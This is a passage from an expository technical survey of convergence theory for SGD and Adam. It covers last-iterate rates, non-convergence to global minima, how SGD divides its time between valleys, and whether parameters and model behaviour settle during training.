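Developers normally keep the last iterate, so recent work has tried to prove the same guarantees for it that the classical theorems prove for the average of the iterates. The rates in this table are for the excess loss and assume that the loss is convex. They omit constants and, in the last three rows, logarithmic factors.

| Further assumptions | Model | Sense | Rate | At T = 10⁶ |
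|---|---|---|---|---|
| bounded slope | average | expectation | 1/√T | 0.001 |
| bounded slope, T known in advance | last | expectation | 1/√T | 0.001 |
| bounded slope, T not known | last | expectation | √(log T/T) | 0.004 |
| smooth | last | expectation | log T/√T | 0.014 |
| smooth, no noise at the minimum | last | expectation | 1/T | 0.000001 |
| smooth, gradient zero at the minimum | last | almost surely | T^(−1/3) | 0.01 |
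| smooth or bounded slope, gradient may not be zero at the minimum | last | almost surely | T^(−1/4) | 0.03 |

The third row comes from *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal* (Kornowski and Shamir, 2026), which proves that no schedule fixed without knowledge of T can guarantee a faster rate, even with exact gradients. A large step just before the stopping time can move the model away from the minimum, while small steps make slow progress, so a schedule that doesn't depend on the stopping time has to compromise at every point. Not knowing T weakens the guarantee only slightly, by a factor of about 4 after a million updates.

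Garrigos, Cortild and colleagues (2025), in *Last-Iterate Complexity of SGD for Convex and Smooth Stochastic Problems*, remove a different obstacle. Earlier theorems for smooth losses assumed one limit on the noise variance for all possible parameters, which is hard to verify. They need the variance to be finite only at the minimum, where they call it σ*². For a constant step size of 1/(Cℓ√T), with C at least 2, the expected excess loss of the last iterate is at most

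9CℓD²/√T + 67 ln(T + 1) σ*²/(Cℓ√T)

where D² is the expected squared distance from the starting point to a minimum. The constants are explicit, so one can see what the guarantee is worth. With ℓ = D² = σ*² = 1, a million updates and C = 2, the bound is 0.48. But smoothness alone limits the excess loss before training to ½ℓD² = 0.5. The best choice of C, about 10, brings the bound down to 0.18. Real runs may do far better, but this is all that the inequality guarantees. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Unbounded Problems* (2026) pursues the same question for variants of SGD that handle constraints and penalty terms.

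With a constant step size, the error floor comes from noise that persists at the minimum. If the model can fit all the data, that noise is zero, and SGD can converge with a constant step size. For this case, Attia, Schliserman and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime*, prove that the last iterate converges at a rate of nearly 1/T with a tuned step size and 1/√T with the large step size 1/ℓ. They study this case partly because large networks can often fit their training data exactly, but they still assume that the loss on each example is convex.

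*Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD* (Ou, Paudice and Wang, 2026) shows with matching upper and lower bounds that the almost sure rates are slower. The lower bounds use a loss with two parameters. In one direction, the loss gets increasingly flat towards the minimum, so the run has to travel far. In the other, the noise has finite variance but occasionally takes very large values. The same step size applies to both directions. Small steps make progress too slow, while with large steps damaging shocks recur forever with probability 1, like the defects with probability 1/n in the earlier example. The expected error can therefore shrink faster than the error along a single run.

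The lower bounds cover every rule that fixes the step size before the current gradient estimate arrives, but generally not gradient clipping, which shortens an update when the estimate is unusually large. Averaging also helps. Under similar assumptions, a suitable average of the iterates converges almost surely at a rate of nearly 1/√T.

Neural networks do not have convex losses, as the two-weight example shows, so none of these rates certifies anything about a language model. For convex losses with bounded slope, a step size that falls linearly to zero gives the last iterate the optimal rate. *Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) nevertheless reports that language models behave much as this theory predicts under such schedules, and cites *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025)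 for the match. This is a good reason to use the theory when choosing a schedule, but the match is an observed regularity and could fail in a new setting without contradicting any theorem.

### Smoothness and noise in real models

Convergence theorems for non-convex problems still assume smoothness and limited noise. *Global Convergence and Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Patel, Zhang and Tian, NeurIPS 2022) shows that ordinary models violate both assumptions. Its examples are a small feed-forward network, a small recurrent network and Poisson regression, a standard statistical model for counts.

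Poisson regression shows what goes wrong. With one parameter, the model predicts an average count of e^(θz) for an input z. Suppose, as in their example, that the input and the count are independent Poisson variables with mean 1. Up to a constant, the expected loss is then

L(θ) = exp(e^θ − 1) − θ

The loss is convex and has a single minimum at θ = 0, where its curvature is 2. The curvature is 56 at θ = 1, about 37,000 at θ = 2 and about 80 billion at θ = 3. No constant ℓ bounds the curvature at every θ, so no step size satisfies η ≤ 1/ℓ and the derivation of the basic bound can't begin. The variance of the gradient estimates is also unbounded.

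Patel and colleagues replace these assumptions with local ones, which require only that the gradient and the noise behave well within any bounded region, but their conclusion is weaker. With probability 1, if the parameters stay bounded, the loss converges and the gradient tends to zero. The theorem does not rule out divergence of the parameters. With one more assumption, the loss converges to a finite value even on diverging runs, but they could not find a simple interpretation of that assumption. They give no rates, because any proposed rate has a counterexample in so broad a class of losses.

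They list the theorem of Mertikopoulos and colleagues among those that depend on the violated assumptions. Its other conditions are also demanding. It limits the slope, which excludes even a parabola, because a parabola's slope grows without end. It also requires bounded sets, and the two-weight network fails this requirement because its zero-loss settings form the curve ab = 1, which runs off to infinity. The common practice of adding a quadratic penalty on large weights would meet this requirement but break the limit on the slope, because the penalty's slope also grows without end. The popular ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, has a kink where the derivative doesn't exist.

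Proofs for particular architectures can sometimes avoid such conditions. A linear network has several layers but no nonlinear activations. It can represent only linear functions, but its loss is still not convex in the weights. *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2026) proves that, for linear networks, the iterates stay bounded and the gradient tends to zero with probability 1. No comparable result covers the networks behind language models. Garrigos and colleagues judge relaxed noise conditions impractical or impossible to verify for most problems, so these conditions are not much help with certification either.

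### Constant steps and Adam

The Robbins–Monro conditions apply to an infinite sequence of step sizes, but a real run has finitely many updates. Any finite list of step sizes can be extended to a sequence that satisfies the conditions or to one that violates them, so inspecting a run cannot settle whether they hold. Many schedules keep the step size roughly constant for most of the run and shrink it at the end. Mertikopoulos and colleagues tested this on a ResNet18 image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They trained with a constant step size and started a final phase of shrinking steps from several points in that run. The training loss improved each time.

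If the step size never shrinks, the parameters generally don't converge. Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen (2026), in *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods*, prove this on a simple quadratic loss with random data for several algorithms that adjust their steps automatically, including Adam, RMSprop and AMSGrad. When step sizes do not tend to zero and batch sizes stay bounded, the parameters do not converge in mean square to any limit, even one that differs from run to run. The basic reason is that convergence requires the updates to shrink to zero, but each update contains fresh noise whose size does not.

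For Adam, the result extends to deep networks with a smooth activation function, squared error and bounded data, provided that no setting of the parameters can bring the expected loss arbitrarily close to zero. Training can still succeed in practice, because the iterates can stay near good parameters. The paper cites a theorem that Adam with a small constant step size spends most of its time near stationary points. But the parameters in such a run do not converge in the mathematical sense, which fits the observation that weights keep moving in practice.

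Adam raises a further problem, because it can converge to the wrong place even when its steps do shrink. It is the standard algorithm for language models, often in an extended variant. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, and it updates the parameter by

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t m/(√v + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (The full algorithm also corrects both averages for their starting value of zero.) Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, apply it to the problem of finding the mean of random data that take two values, which is the parabola again. SGD with suitably shrinking steps converges to the mean. Adam does so only if the data are symmetrically distributed, which for two values means that they are equally likely.

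The bias arises because an unusually large gradient also raises v, so Adam shrinks the updates that come from rare, large values. Suppose the data are 0 with probability 0.9 and 10 with probability 0.1, so the mean is 1. In the extreme case where both running averages keep only the latest gradient, Adam moves by about η_t toward each new data point, however far away it is. Its updates then balance at the median, which is 0.

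In practice, v has a longer memory, set by β₂, and each gradient is an average over a batch of M examples. The paper proves that if the loss is strongly convex, the run stays bounded, and the batches are large enough, then the distance from the minimum is at most a constant times (1 − β₂)/M plus a term that vanishes with the step size. With the common values β₂ = 0.95 or 0.999 and large batches, the first term may well be negligible.

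Positive theorems for Adam also exist. *A Survey of Optimization Methods for Training DL Models* (Wang and Choromanska, 2025) lists a rate of ln K/√K after K updates for non-convex losses. The rate is for the size of the gradient and assumes smoothness and bounded variance. The symmetry theorem gives simple problems in which the gradient does not tend to zero when β₂ and the batch size are fixed, so a rate like this has to let Adam's settings change with the length of the run. The error bound for fixed settings states only that suitable constants exist, without giving their values, so a developer cannot use it to compute how far from the minimum a particular run has stopped.

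## Which of the possible end points training reaches

Even if noise drives SGD away from strict saddles, a run can settle in a poor local minimum. Some assumptions about the loss guarantee that training reaches the lowest attainable value. When these assumptions don't hold, other theorems describe how often training fails to reach that value and how much of its time SGD spends in each valley of the loss.

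### Conditions that guarantee a global minimum

The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality requires that, for some μ > 0 and every θ,

‖∇L(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ(L(θ) − L*)

where L* is the lowest attainable loss. The gradient can then be small only where the loss is close to L*, so every stationary point is a global minimiser. The loss need not be convex.

The proof for plain gradient descent takes two lines. With exact gradients and a step size of 1/ℓ, where ℓ is the smoothness constant, the one-step inequality for SGD becomes

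L(θ_{t+1}) ≤ L(θ_t) − ‖∇L(θ_t)‖²/(2ℓ)

Replacing the squared gradient by its PL lower bound and subtracting L* from both sides gives

L(θ_{t+1}) − L* ≤ (1 − μ/ℓ)(L(θ_t) − L*)

Each update therefore removes at least a fixed fraction of the excess loss. If μ/ℓ = 0.01, then 1,000 updates make the excess about 23,000 times smaller. Optimisation theorists call this linear convergence, because the logarithm of the excess falls at least as fast as a straight line. For SGD with a small constant step size η and noise variance σ², the same substitution gives the same kind of decrease, but only down to a floor of ηℓσ²/(2μ).

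The PL inequality does not hold everywhere even for the two-weight network from the previous section. If its loss is ½(1 − ab)², the squared gradient norm is exactly 2(a² + b²) times the loss, so the inequality holds in any region where a² + b² stays above some μ > 0. But at the saddle a = b = 0 the gradient is zero and the loss is ½, and that point alone rules out a single μ > 0 for all weights.

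A local version avoids this problem by looking only at a ball around the starting point. An and Lu (2023), in *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent under a local Łojasiewicz condition*, assume that the lowest loss is zero and that

4L(θ_0) < r²α

where α is the smallest value of ‖∇L‖²/L within distance r of the start θ_0. The ball must be steep enough for the loss to reach zero before the parameters leave it. The two-weight network meets this condition if it starts at a = 1 and b = 0.8, with r = 0.5, because the left side is 0.08 and the right side is about 0.30. From a = b = 0.1 it fails for every r, although gradient descent with small steps still reaches zero loss from there. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

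For SGD, An and Lu prove that a run with a low enough starting loss stays within a ball around its starting point with probability at least 1 − δ. On such runs, the loss falls to zero geometrically and the parameters converge. They show that the expected loss shrinks by a fixed factor at each update, so the expected step lengths also shrink and their sum is finite. Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that the run leaves the ball.

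This theorem has demanding assumptions. The starting loss must already be low, the noise must shrink along with the loss, and the loss must stay above some positive level near the edge of the ball. An and Lu also give an example in which noise of bounded variance drives the run out of the ball with probability 1. But they rotate every noise vector into the same direction, so the noise pushes steadily one way instead of averaging to zero, and we can infer little from the example about ordinary SGD.

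Very wide networks satisfy PL-type conditions because they behave almost linearly in their parameters during training. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes*, survey the widths needed to prove this for N training examples. The width has to grow like N² with ordinary Gaussian initialisation, but only like N with special initialisation or infinite depth. For 50,000 images, a width of N² would be 2.5 billion neurons per layer, ignoring constants.

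Proofs for networks of ordinary width restrict the data instead. Sourav Chatterjee constructed such networks that satisfy the local condition, but the inputs must have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples. A 32-by-32-pixel colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the construction could handle at most 3,072 such images. An and Lu also confine the parameters to a subset they call "somewhat artificial" to keep the loss positive near the edge of the ball.

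### Why ReLU networks can miss the exact minimum

Arnulf Jentzen and several co-authors have proved results in the opposite direction. Their proofs rely on inactive neurons. If a ReLU neuron with weights w and bias b has w·x + b < 0 for every input x, it always outputs zero, and small changes to w and b do not affect the loss. The gradient with respect to w and b is therefore zero, so if a neuron starts inactive, neither SGD nor Adam ever changes its weights or bias, and it stays inactive.

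In *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, Jentzen and Riekert (2024) study networks with one hidden layer and squared error. They prove that as the width tends to infinity, the probability that the expected loss stays above its lowest attainable value tends to 1. They assume that no setting of the parameters reproduces the target function exactly. This excludes overparameterised networks, which can fit all their data. Other work has proved convergence to a global minimum for those networks.

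A later theorem, from *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025), covers deep networks and the empirical loss. It assumes that the training inputs are all different and that the best attainable empirical loss is above zero. If at least three neurons in the first hidden layer are inactive, the network's loss cannot get arbitrarily close to that best value. The probability that training fails to get arbitrarily close approaches 1 at least exponentially fast as the first layer gets wider or the network gets deeper. The result holds for SGD, Adam and several other methods with any step sizes, including negative ones, because no step size can reactivate a neuron whose gradient is zero.

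A small calculation shows where the effect of width comes from. Suppose the input is a single number between −1 and 1, and each neuron's weight w and bias b start as independent standard normal variables. A neuron is inactive if b < −|w|, which happens with probability 1/4. A layer of ten neurons has fewer than three inactive ones about 53% of the time. For a layer of 50, the chance is below one in 10,000.

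The same calculation suggests that the theorem is much weaker when there are many inputs. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, a neuron is inactive only if −b exceeds the sum of the absolute values of the ten weights. This has a probability below one in 100,000, so a layer would need hundreds of thousands of neurons for three inactive ones to be likely. For a photograph, the required width would be astronomical. A real network could still miss the minimum for other reasons, but this proof would not show that it does.

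A deep network gives the same output for every input if every neuron in one of its hidden layers is inactive. Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025) use this in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* to prove that, for any fully connected architecture with a suitable activation such as ReLU, training has a nonzero probability of not reaching the lowest expected loss. They assume only that the best prediction depends on the input and that some mild technical conditions hold. They describe the conclusion as rather weak, since the probability could be tiny.

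They also prove that the probability tends to 1 for networks that are very deep relative to their width. A later layer of width 10 has 110 weights and biases, and it is certain to be inactive if they all start negative, which happens with probability 2^(−110) under a symmetric initialisation. By this argument alone, a network would need about 10³³ such layers before an inactive one became likely.

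In all these theorems, the probability is over the random starting parameters and the data. It is "high" in the limit of ever larger networks, so the theorems give no figure for a particular network.

Theorems showing that training fails to reach the best attainable loss are compatible with low loss in practice, because they give no lower bound on how far above the best the final loss is. If a quarter of the neurons in a layer of 1,000 are inactive, the network can still do anything it could with 750 neurons in that layer, and the best loss with 750 may be only negligibly higher than with 1,000. Jentzen and Riekert prove that the loss has local minimisers at a hierarchy of levels, and they cite work on simplified networks in which training provably reaches levels close to the best. Do and colleagues likewise emphasise that training may succeed by reaching a slightly suboptimal loss.

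These results are consistent with the positive theorems for very wide networks, because those theorems assume that the lowest training loss is zero. But any safety argument that describes the trained model as the exact minimiser of its loss needs a different justification.

### How SGD divides its time between valleys

SGD with a constant step size keeps moving instead of settling at a point. In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) work out how much time it spends near each group of stationary points over a very long run. Their result is for small step sizes and uses large-deviations theory, the branch of probability that estimates how unlikely rare events are.

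The rare event here is a climb. Going downhill requires no help from the noise, but climbing out of a valley requires many noisy gradients that happen to push uphill. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every direction, a path θ(s) has the cost

(1/(2σ²)) ∫ ‖dθ/ds + ∇L(θ(s))‖² ds

A path that follows the gradient downhill has zero action. The path of least action for a climb retraces such a path in reverse, and a climb of height h then has action 2h/σ². The probability of a transition with action B is roughly exp(−B/η), where η is the step size, so halving the step size squares this small probability.

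The costs determine an energy E_i for each group i of connected stationary points. To compute it, draw one arrow out of every other group, so that following the arrows always leads to i, and add up the costs of the arrows. E_i is the smallest total that any such drawing can achieve. The share of time near group i is then roughly proportional to

exp(−E_i/η)

A group of critical points has low energy if SGD can reach it easily from everywhere else. Azizian and colleagues prove that SGD spends all but an exponentially small share of its time near the groups with the lowest energy. They also prove that for every group of saddles or maxima, there is a group of local minimisers that SGD visits exponentially more often.

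Suppose a loss with one parameter has two valleys. Valley A has a minimum loss of 0, valley B has a minimum loss of 0.1, and the barrier between them peaks at a loss of 0.5. With noise variance σ² = 1, the transition energy is 2 × (0.5 − 0) = 1 from A to B and 2 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.8 from B to A. The energy of each valley is the transition energy into it from the other, so E_A = 0.8 and E_B = 1. Training therefore spends about exp(0.2/η) times as long in A as in B, which is about 7 times as long for a step size of η = 0.1 and 55 times as long for η = 0.05.

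In this case the result agrees with a Boltzmann distribution of the loss. In physics, a Boltzmann distribution gives a state of energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E/T), where T is the temperature. Here the step size acts as the temperature and the energy is 2/σ² times the loss, up to a constant that cancels, so deeper valleys are always more likely.

The agreement depends on the noise being equally strong everywhere. Suppose the noise variance is still 1 on A's side of the barrier but only 0.5 on B's side. The difficulty of leaving B, measured as twice the barrier height divided by the noise variance, is now 2 × 0.4/0.5 = 1.6, while the difficulty of leaving A is still 1. For η = 0.1, SGD spends about 400 times as long in B as in A, although B has the higher loss. SGD spends more time in the valley that is harder to leave, and that depends on the noise as well as the depth.

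The noise in real training varies from place to place. Azizian and colleagues cite experiments on deep networks in which its variance grew in proportion to the loss. Under a model like this, they show that flatness affects the long-run distribution more than depth does. The difficulty of a climb then depends on the logarithm of the loss, so lowering the loss at the bottom from 0.1 to 0.001 makes the climb to 0.5 only about four times as hard. If the loss at the bottom is zero, the noise vanishes there, the difficulty becomes infinite, and a run that reaches that point stays. The theorem excludes this case by requiring some noise in every direction at every θ.

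Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic gradient descent in the saddle-to-saddle regime of deep linear networks*, approximate SGD by a continuous random process and follow how strongly the network has learned each independent component of a linear target. If the training labels are exact, each component's long-run distribution is a single point, the same one that noiseless training reaches. Random errors in the labels spread it into an approximately Boltzmann distribution. The derivation assumes that the layers stay aligned and balanced in a special way during training, though in experiments the predictions held qualitatively without this assumption.

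### The time to reach the global minimum

A long-run distribution can take very long to appear. For the same class of problems, the 2025 paper by Azizian and colleagues estimates the average number of updates τ before SGD first comes close to a global minimiser:

E[τ] ≈ exp(E/η)

Here E is an energy that depends on the starting point and on how difficult the transitions are. In the two-valley example with equal noise, a run that starts in B must climb 0.4, so E = 0.8.

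| Step size | Long-run share of time in A | Rough average number of updates to get from B to A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | 3,000 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 9 million |
| 0.02 | 99.995% | 2 × 10¹⁷ |

Smaller steps concentrate the long-run distribution on the better valley, but they make the time needed to reach it exponentially longer. The figures in the table are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The theorem gives matching upper and lower bounds on the exponent, up to an arbitrarily small error, but that error is divided by η and can still change the number of updates by a large factor.

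With more than two valleys, the average wait depends on traps that most runs may never enter. Suppose a third valley C, with a loss of 0.02, lies on the far side of B behind a barrier of height 0.6. For η = 0.05, about 2% of runs from B cross into C before they reach A. Climbing out of C takes about 12 billion updates, so these few runs raise the average wait from about 9 million updates to over 200 million, while the wait for a typical run hardly changes.

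Azizian and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on a function of two parameters with three valleys. They ran SGD 500 times for each of several step sizes η, starting from the middle valley. The average time to reach the global minimum grew exponentially with 1/η, at close to the predicted rate. The distribution of times had two peaks, roughly one for runs that went straight to the global minimum and one for runs that fell into the other outer valley first.

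The exponential wait disappears if every local minimum is global. According to the survey in the same paper, some architectures have this property if one hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are training examples. Narrower networks generally have local minima that are not global, but with N training examples, hidden layers of about √N neurons can be enough to make these minima arbitrarily shallow. For 50,000 examples, that is about 224 neurons, again ignoring constants. This may help explain why training rarely seems to get stuck at a high loss. But the time estimate, like the long-run distribution, assumes that the noise never vanishes, and the paper leaves networks that fit their data perfectly to future work.

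### One draw from the distribution

Suppose a developer trains in the two-valley example with equal noise and a step size of 0.05, starting in valley B and stopping after a million updates. The long-run distribution gives valley A 98% of the weight. But escaping valley B takes about nine million updates on average, so the chance that this run has reached A is only about 11% (if the chance of escape is the same at every update). When a run is short compared with its escape times, the starting point predicts the final valley better than the long-run distribution does.

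Many training schedules also shrink the step size at the end, which makes further escapes much less likely. If the step size tends to zero, the group of stationary points where a run settles depends heavily on its starting point and on early chance events. According to the 2024 paper by Azizian and colleagues, no known result quantifies how likely a run is to settle in each group.

Even if a run lasted long enough for its starting point to stop mattering, the distribution would give only the odds of each possible final model. To compute those odds, the developer would need the barrier heights and the noise across the whole loss surface, and Azizian and colleagues call estimating these energies an open challenge. Measuring the finished model's loss would immediately show whether training had ended in valley A or valley B. But it wouldn't distinguish between two valleys with the same loss,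 whose models may still respond differently to new inputs.

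## Convergence of parameters and convergence of behaviour

Theorems about SGD describe the loss or the parameters, but people who use a model encounter only its behaviour. The parameters and the behaviour can each settle without the other, and a steady loss does not rule out lasting changes in both.

### Two counterexamples

Suppose a model has one parameter w, and its action is left if w is negative and right if w is positive. If the parameter after n updates is w_n = (−1)^n/n, it takes the values −1, 1/2, −1/3, 1/4, … and converges to 0, but the action alternates between left and right forever. Gradient descent can produce the same behaviour. On the loss ½w² with a step size of 1.9, each update multiplies w by −0.9, so the parameter and the loss both converge to zero while the action changes at every update.

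The action never settles because the options tie exactly at the limit w = 0. If the best option instead leads the others by a gap γ in the limit, the choice stops changing once every score stays less than γ/2 from its limit. Exact ties are rare in a large model, but near ties are not, and on those inputs the choice can keep flipping until late in training.

Logistic regression gives the opposite case. It assigns an input x to class +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). Suppose the training examples are x = 1 in class +1 and x = −1 in class −1. The loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), which falls as w grows and has no minimum. From w = 0 with a step size of 1, the first update gives w = ½, after which the model always classifies both examples correctly. But the weight grows without bound, reaching about 14 after a million updates and 21 after a billion.

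With several weights, the same thing happens whenever a linear boundary separates the two classes. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proves that the direction of the weights converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the closest examples. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that the direction is the meaningful object because there is no finite minimiser. A linear classifier's labels depend only on the direction, so the label of every input not exactly on the final boundary eventually stops changing.

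The direction of the weights can take a very long time to converge. According to *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023), the error in the direction shrinks like 1/log t, even with large constant step sizes. Halving 1/log t requires squaring the number of updates, for example from a million to a trillion. Ignoring constants, the model could still change its label for an input at an angle of 0.02 radians from the final boundary after e^50, or about 5 × 10²¹, updates.

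As the weights grow, every predicted probability tends to 0 or 1. If a held-out example lies on the wrong side of the boundary, the model becomes increasingly confident in the wrong answer, and the loss on that example grows without limit. Soudry and colleagues note that validation loss can therefore rise while the direction of the weights is still improving.

### When continuity is enough

The usual activation functions, including ReLU, are continuous, so a network's output probabilities are a continuous function of its parameters. If the parameters converge to θ*, the probabilities for any fixed input therefore converge to those of the model with parameters θ*. The continuous mapping theorem extends this to random training runs: if the parameters converge almost surely, in probability or in distribution, the output probabilities converge in the same sense.

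This guarantee covers each input separately, and the output may take much longer to converge on some inputs than on others. For example, if a model outputs θx and its parameter after n updates is θ_n = 1/n, the output tends to zero for every x, but after n updates it is still 1 at x = n. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length has finitely many possible prompts, so its probabilities eventually come close to their limits on all of them at once. But there are so many possible prompts that this gives no useful bound on the number of updates needed.

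Continuity also fails wherever a system makes a discrete choice, because a small change in the parameters can change the choice when the options are nearly tied. This applies to software that always picks the most probable word, a filter with a threshold, and a network that sends each input to one of several specialised parts.

Small differences in probability can also add up over a long text, because a language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Suppose that two checkpoints, given the same preceding text, never differ by more than ε in the probability of any set of next tokens. One can then couple their random draws so that they choose the same token with probability at least 1 − ε. While they agree, they continue from the same text, so they agree on all T tokens with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. For any property of the whole output, their probabilities therefore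 differ by at most

1 − (1 − ε)^T ≤ Tε

With ε = 0.001, this bound is 63% for 1,000 tokens and 99.995% for 10,000. The worst case can occur, for example when one checkpoint never produces a certain token and the other produces it with probability 0.001 at every position. Nearly every 10,000-token output from the second will then contain that token. To keep the bound below 1% at this length, ε has to be about one in a million. Many real differences are harmless, such as a choice between synonyms, but a proof about single tokens doesn't distinguish them from harmful ones.

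### Nesterov's method

The loss can also converge without the parameters, if they keep drifting along a flat valley floor. For decades nobody knew whether this could happen on a convex loss with the accelerated gradient method that Yurii Nesterov published in 1983. The method extrapolates along its previous move before it takes a gradient step:

y_k = θ_k + α_k(θ_k − θ_{k−1})

θ_{k+1} = y_k − ∇L(y_k)/ℓ

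Here ℓ is the smoothness constant and α_k rises towards 1. For a convex loss and exact gradients, with a standard choice of α_k, the excess loss after k updates is at most

2ℓ‖θ_0 − θ*‖²/(k + 1)²

where θ* is any minimiser. The guarantee for plain gradient descent shrinks only like 1/k. But researchers already knew that the iterates of plain gradient descent converge to a single minimiser, and they had no such proof for Nesterov's method.

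Jang and Ryu (2025), in *Point Convergence of Nesterov's Accelerated Gradient Method*, proved that its iterates do converge. The proof starts from a known fact. For each minimiser a, there is an "energy" that never increases during the run:

E_k(a) = t_{k−1}²(L(θ_k) − L*) + (ℓ/2)‖z_k − a‖²

Here t_k is a growing sequence of numbers and z_k is an auxiliary point that one can compute from the iterates. Since the energy is never negative, it converges. Now suppose the iterates kept returning arbitrarily close to two minimisers, a and b. In the difference E_k(a) − E_k(b), the loss terms cancel. Some algebra then shows that

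h_k = ‖θ_k − a‖² − ‖θ_k − b‖²

converges to a single number. But h_k is close to −‖a − b‖² whenever the iterate is near a, and close to +‖a − b‖² whenever it is near b. Both can hold again and again only if a = b.

Jang and Ryu found the argument in October 2025 with GPT-5 Pro, a model from OpenAI. They estimate that about 80% of the arguments it generated were incorrect. They filtered those out and developed the rest. Their first proof was for a continuous-time version of the method, and adapting it to the actual algorithm was fairly easy. They later withdrew a further claim about versions with weaker friction because they had overlooked an error in an AI-generated proof. *The Iterates of Nesterov's Accelerated Algorithm Converge in The Critical Regimes* (Boţ, Fadili and Nguyen, 2025) builds on the announcement of the continuous-time result and reaches the same conclusion for the algorithm.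 It also covers infinite-dimensional problems and a variant for losses with a non-smooth part.

So even with no noise and no bad local minima, a sharp theorem about the loss left open for 42 years whether the parameters converge. How much parameter convergence matters for behaviour depends on the model. In least-squares regression, all minimisers make the same predictions on the training inputs, so moving among them would change the outputs only on other inputs.

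### Weights that keep moving

In neural networks, the parameters often keep moving after the loss has levelled off. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) starts from earlier experiments in which the gradient did not vanish and continued training changed the parameters significantly. In one, a ResNet101 image classifier trained on ImageNet with a constant step size made no clear progress after about 50 passes through the data, but the gradient was no smaller after 300. A small language model behaved similarly. On CIFAR-10, a smaller set of images that the network could fit completely, the gradient did go to zero.

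The loss can hold steady while the gradient stays away from zero. For example, on the loss ½w² with a step size of exactly 2, each update turns w into −w. From any nonzero starting point, the loss is constant, the gradient never shrinks, and a model that acts on the sign of w changes its action at every update.

Similarly, the parameters of a large network trained with noise may approach a long-run distribution. Such a distribution is an invariant measure, meaning that an SGD update leaves it unchanged. Once the parameters follow this distribution, the expected loss also stays the same, although each individual model keeps changing.

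A flat average is weak evidence even for this. Over n updates, the average change in the loss per update is

(L(θ_n) − L(θ_0))/n

which tends to zero for any sequence of parameters whose loss stays within fixed bounds. It does not follow that the parameters are near a stationary point, or even that the loss has a limit.

Chandramoorthy and colleagues therefore make a separate assumption, that the average loss over time on each example tends to the same value from almost every starting point. To support it, they trained the image classifier VGG16 on CIFAR-10 from four starting points. The weights followed four separate paths, but the test accuracies settled into the same range of fluctuation. Four runs is a small sample. Also, the average loss over time on a photograph could be stable even if the network keeps switching between the right label and a wrong one.

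In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) took five image classifiers already trained on ImageNet and measured how their parameters moved during ten more passes through the data. The length of each update stayed nearly constant, while the squared distance from the starting parameters kept growing in proportion to k^c after k updates, where c = 1 would correspond to an ordinary random walk.

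For one of the networks, ResNet-18, they also varied the step size, the batch size and the momentum, which is the share of the previous update carried into the next. A theory that treats the loss near the end of training as a quadratic bowl accurately predicted the length of the updates in each case. Larger step sizes reduced the exponent c, because the network oscillated more and its updates partly cancelled. The experiment shows that the parameters drift while overall performance stays steady, but the study did not track how the network's answers to individual images changed.

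### Equilibrium in function space

Some of this movement has no effect on behaviour. Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale internal signals so that multiplying the preceding weights by a positive constant leaves the output unchanged. Developers usually combine these layers with weight decay, which multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each update, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the decay.

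Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, study what happens to such weights. Because the output does not depend on their length, the gradient is perpendicular to the weight vector w, and its size is G/‖w‖ for some G that depends only on the direction of w. By Pythagoras' theorem, each update changes the squared length to about

(1 − 2ηλ)‖w‖² + η²G²/‖w‖²

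Weight decay shortens the vector and the gradient step lengthens it. If G is roughly constant, the length settles where the two effects balance, and each update then turns the vector by about √(2ηλ) radians. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this is 0.01 radians, or about 0.6 degrees, per update for as long as training lasts. *Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) therefore warns that convergence of the weights' length does not mean the weights themselves have converged.

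The direction does affect the output, so an individual network keeps changing its answers. But Li and colleagues conjecture that, for each input, the distribution of outputs across training runs reaches an equilibrium that doesn't depend on how the runs began, after a number of updates proportional to 1/(ηλ). With the numbers above, 1/(ηλ) is 20,000. Classical bounds on the time for the distribution of the parameters to stop depending on their starting point grow exponentially in 1/η.

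To test the conjecture, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using three different schedules with 500 runs each. From the 81st pass through the data, all three schedules had the same value of ηλ, and their average error rates then coincided. They also estimated how much the distribution of predicted digits for individual test images differed between schedules. The estimated difference kept shrinking as they included more runs, as one would expect if the true distributions were the same.

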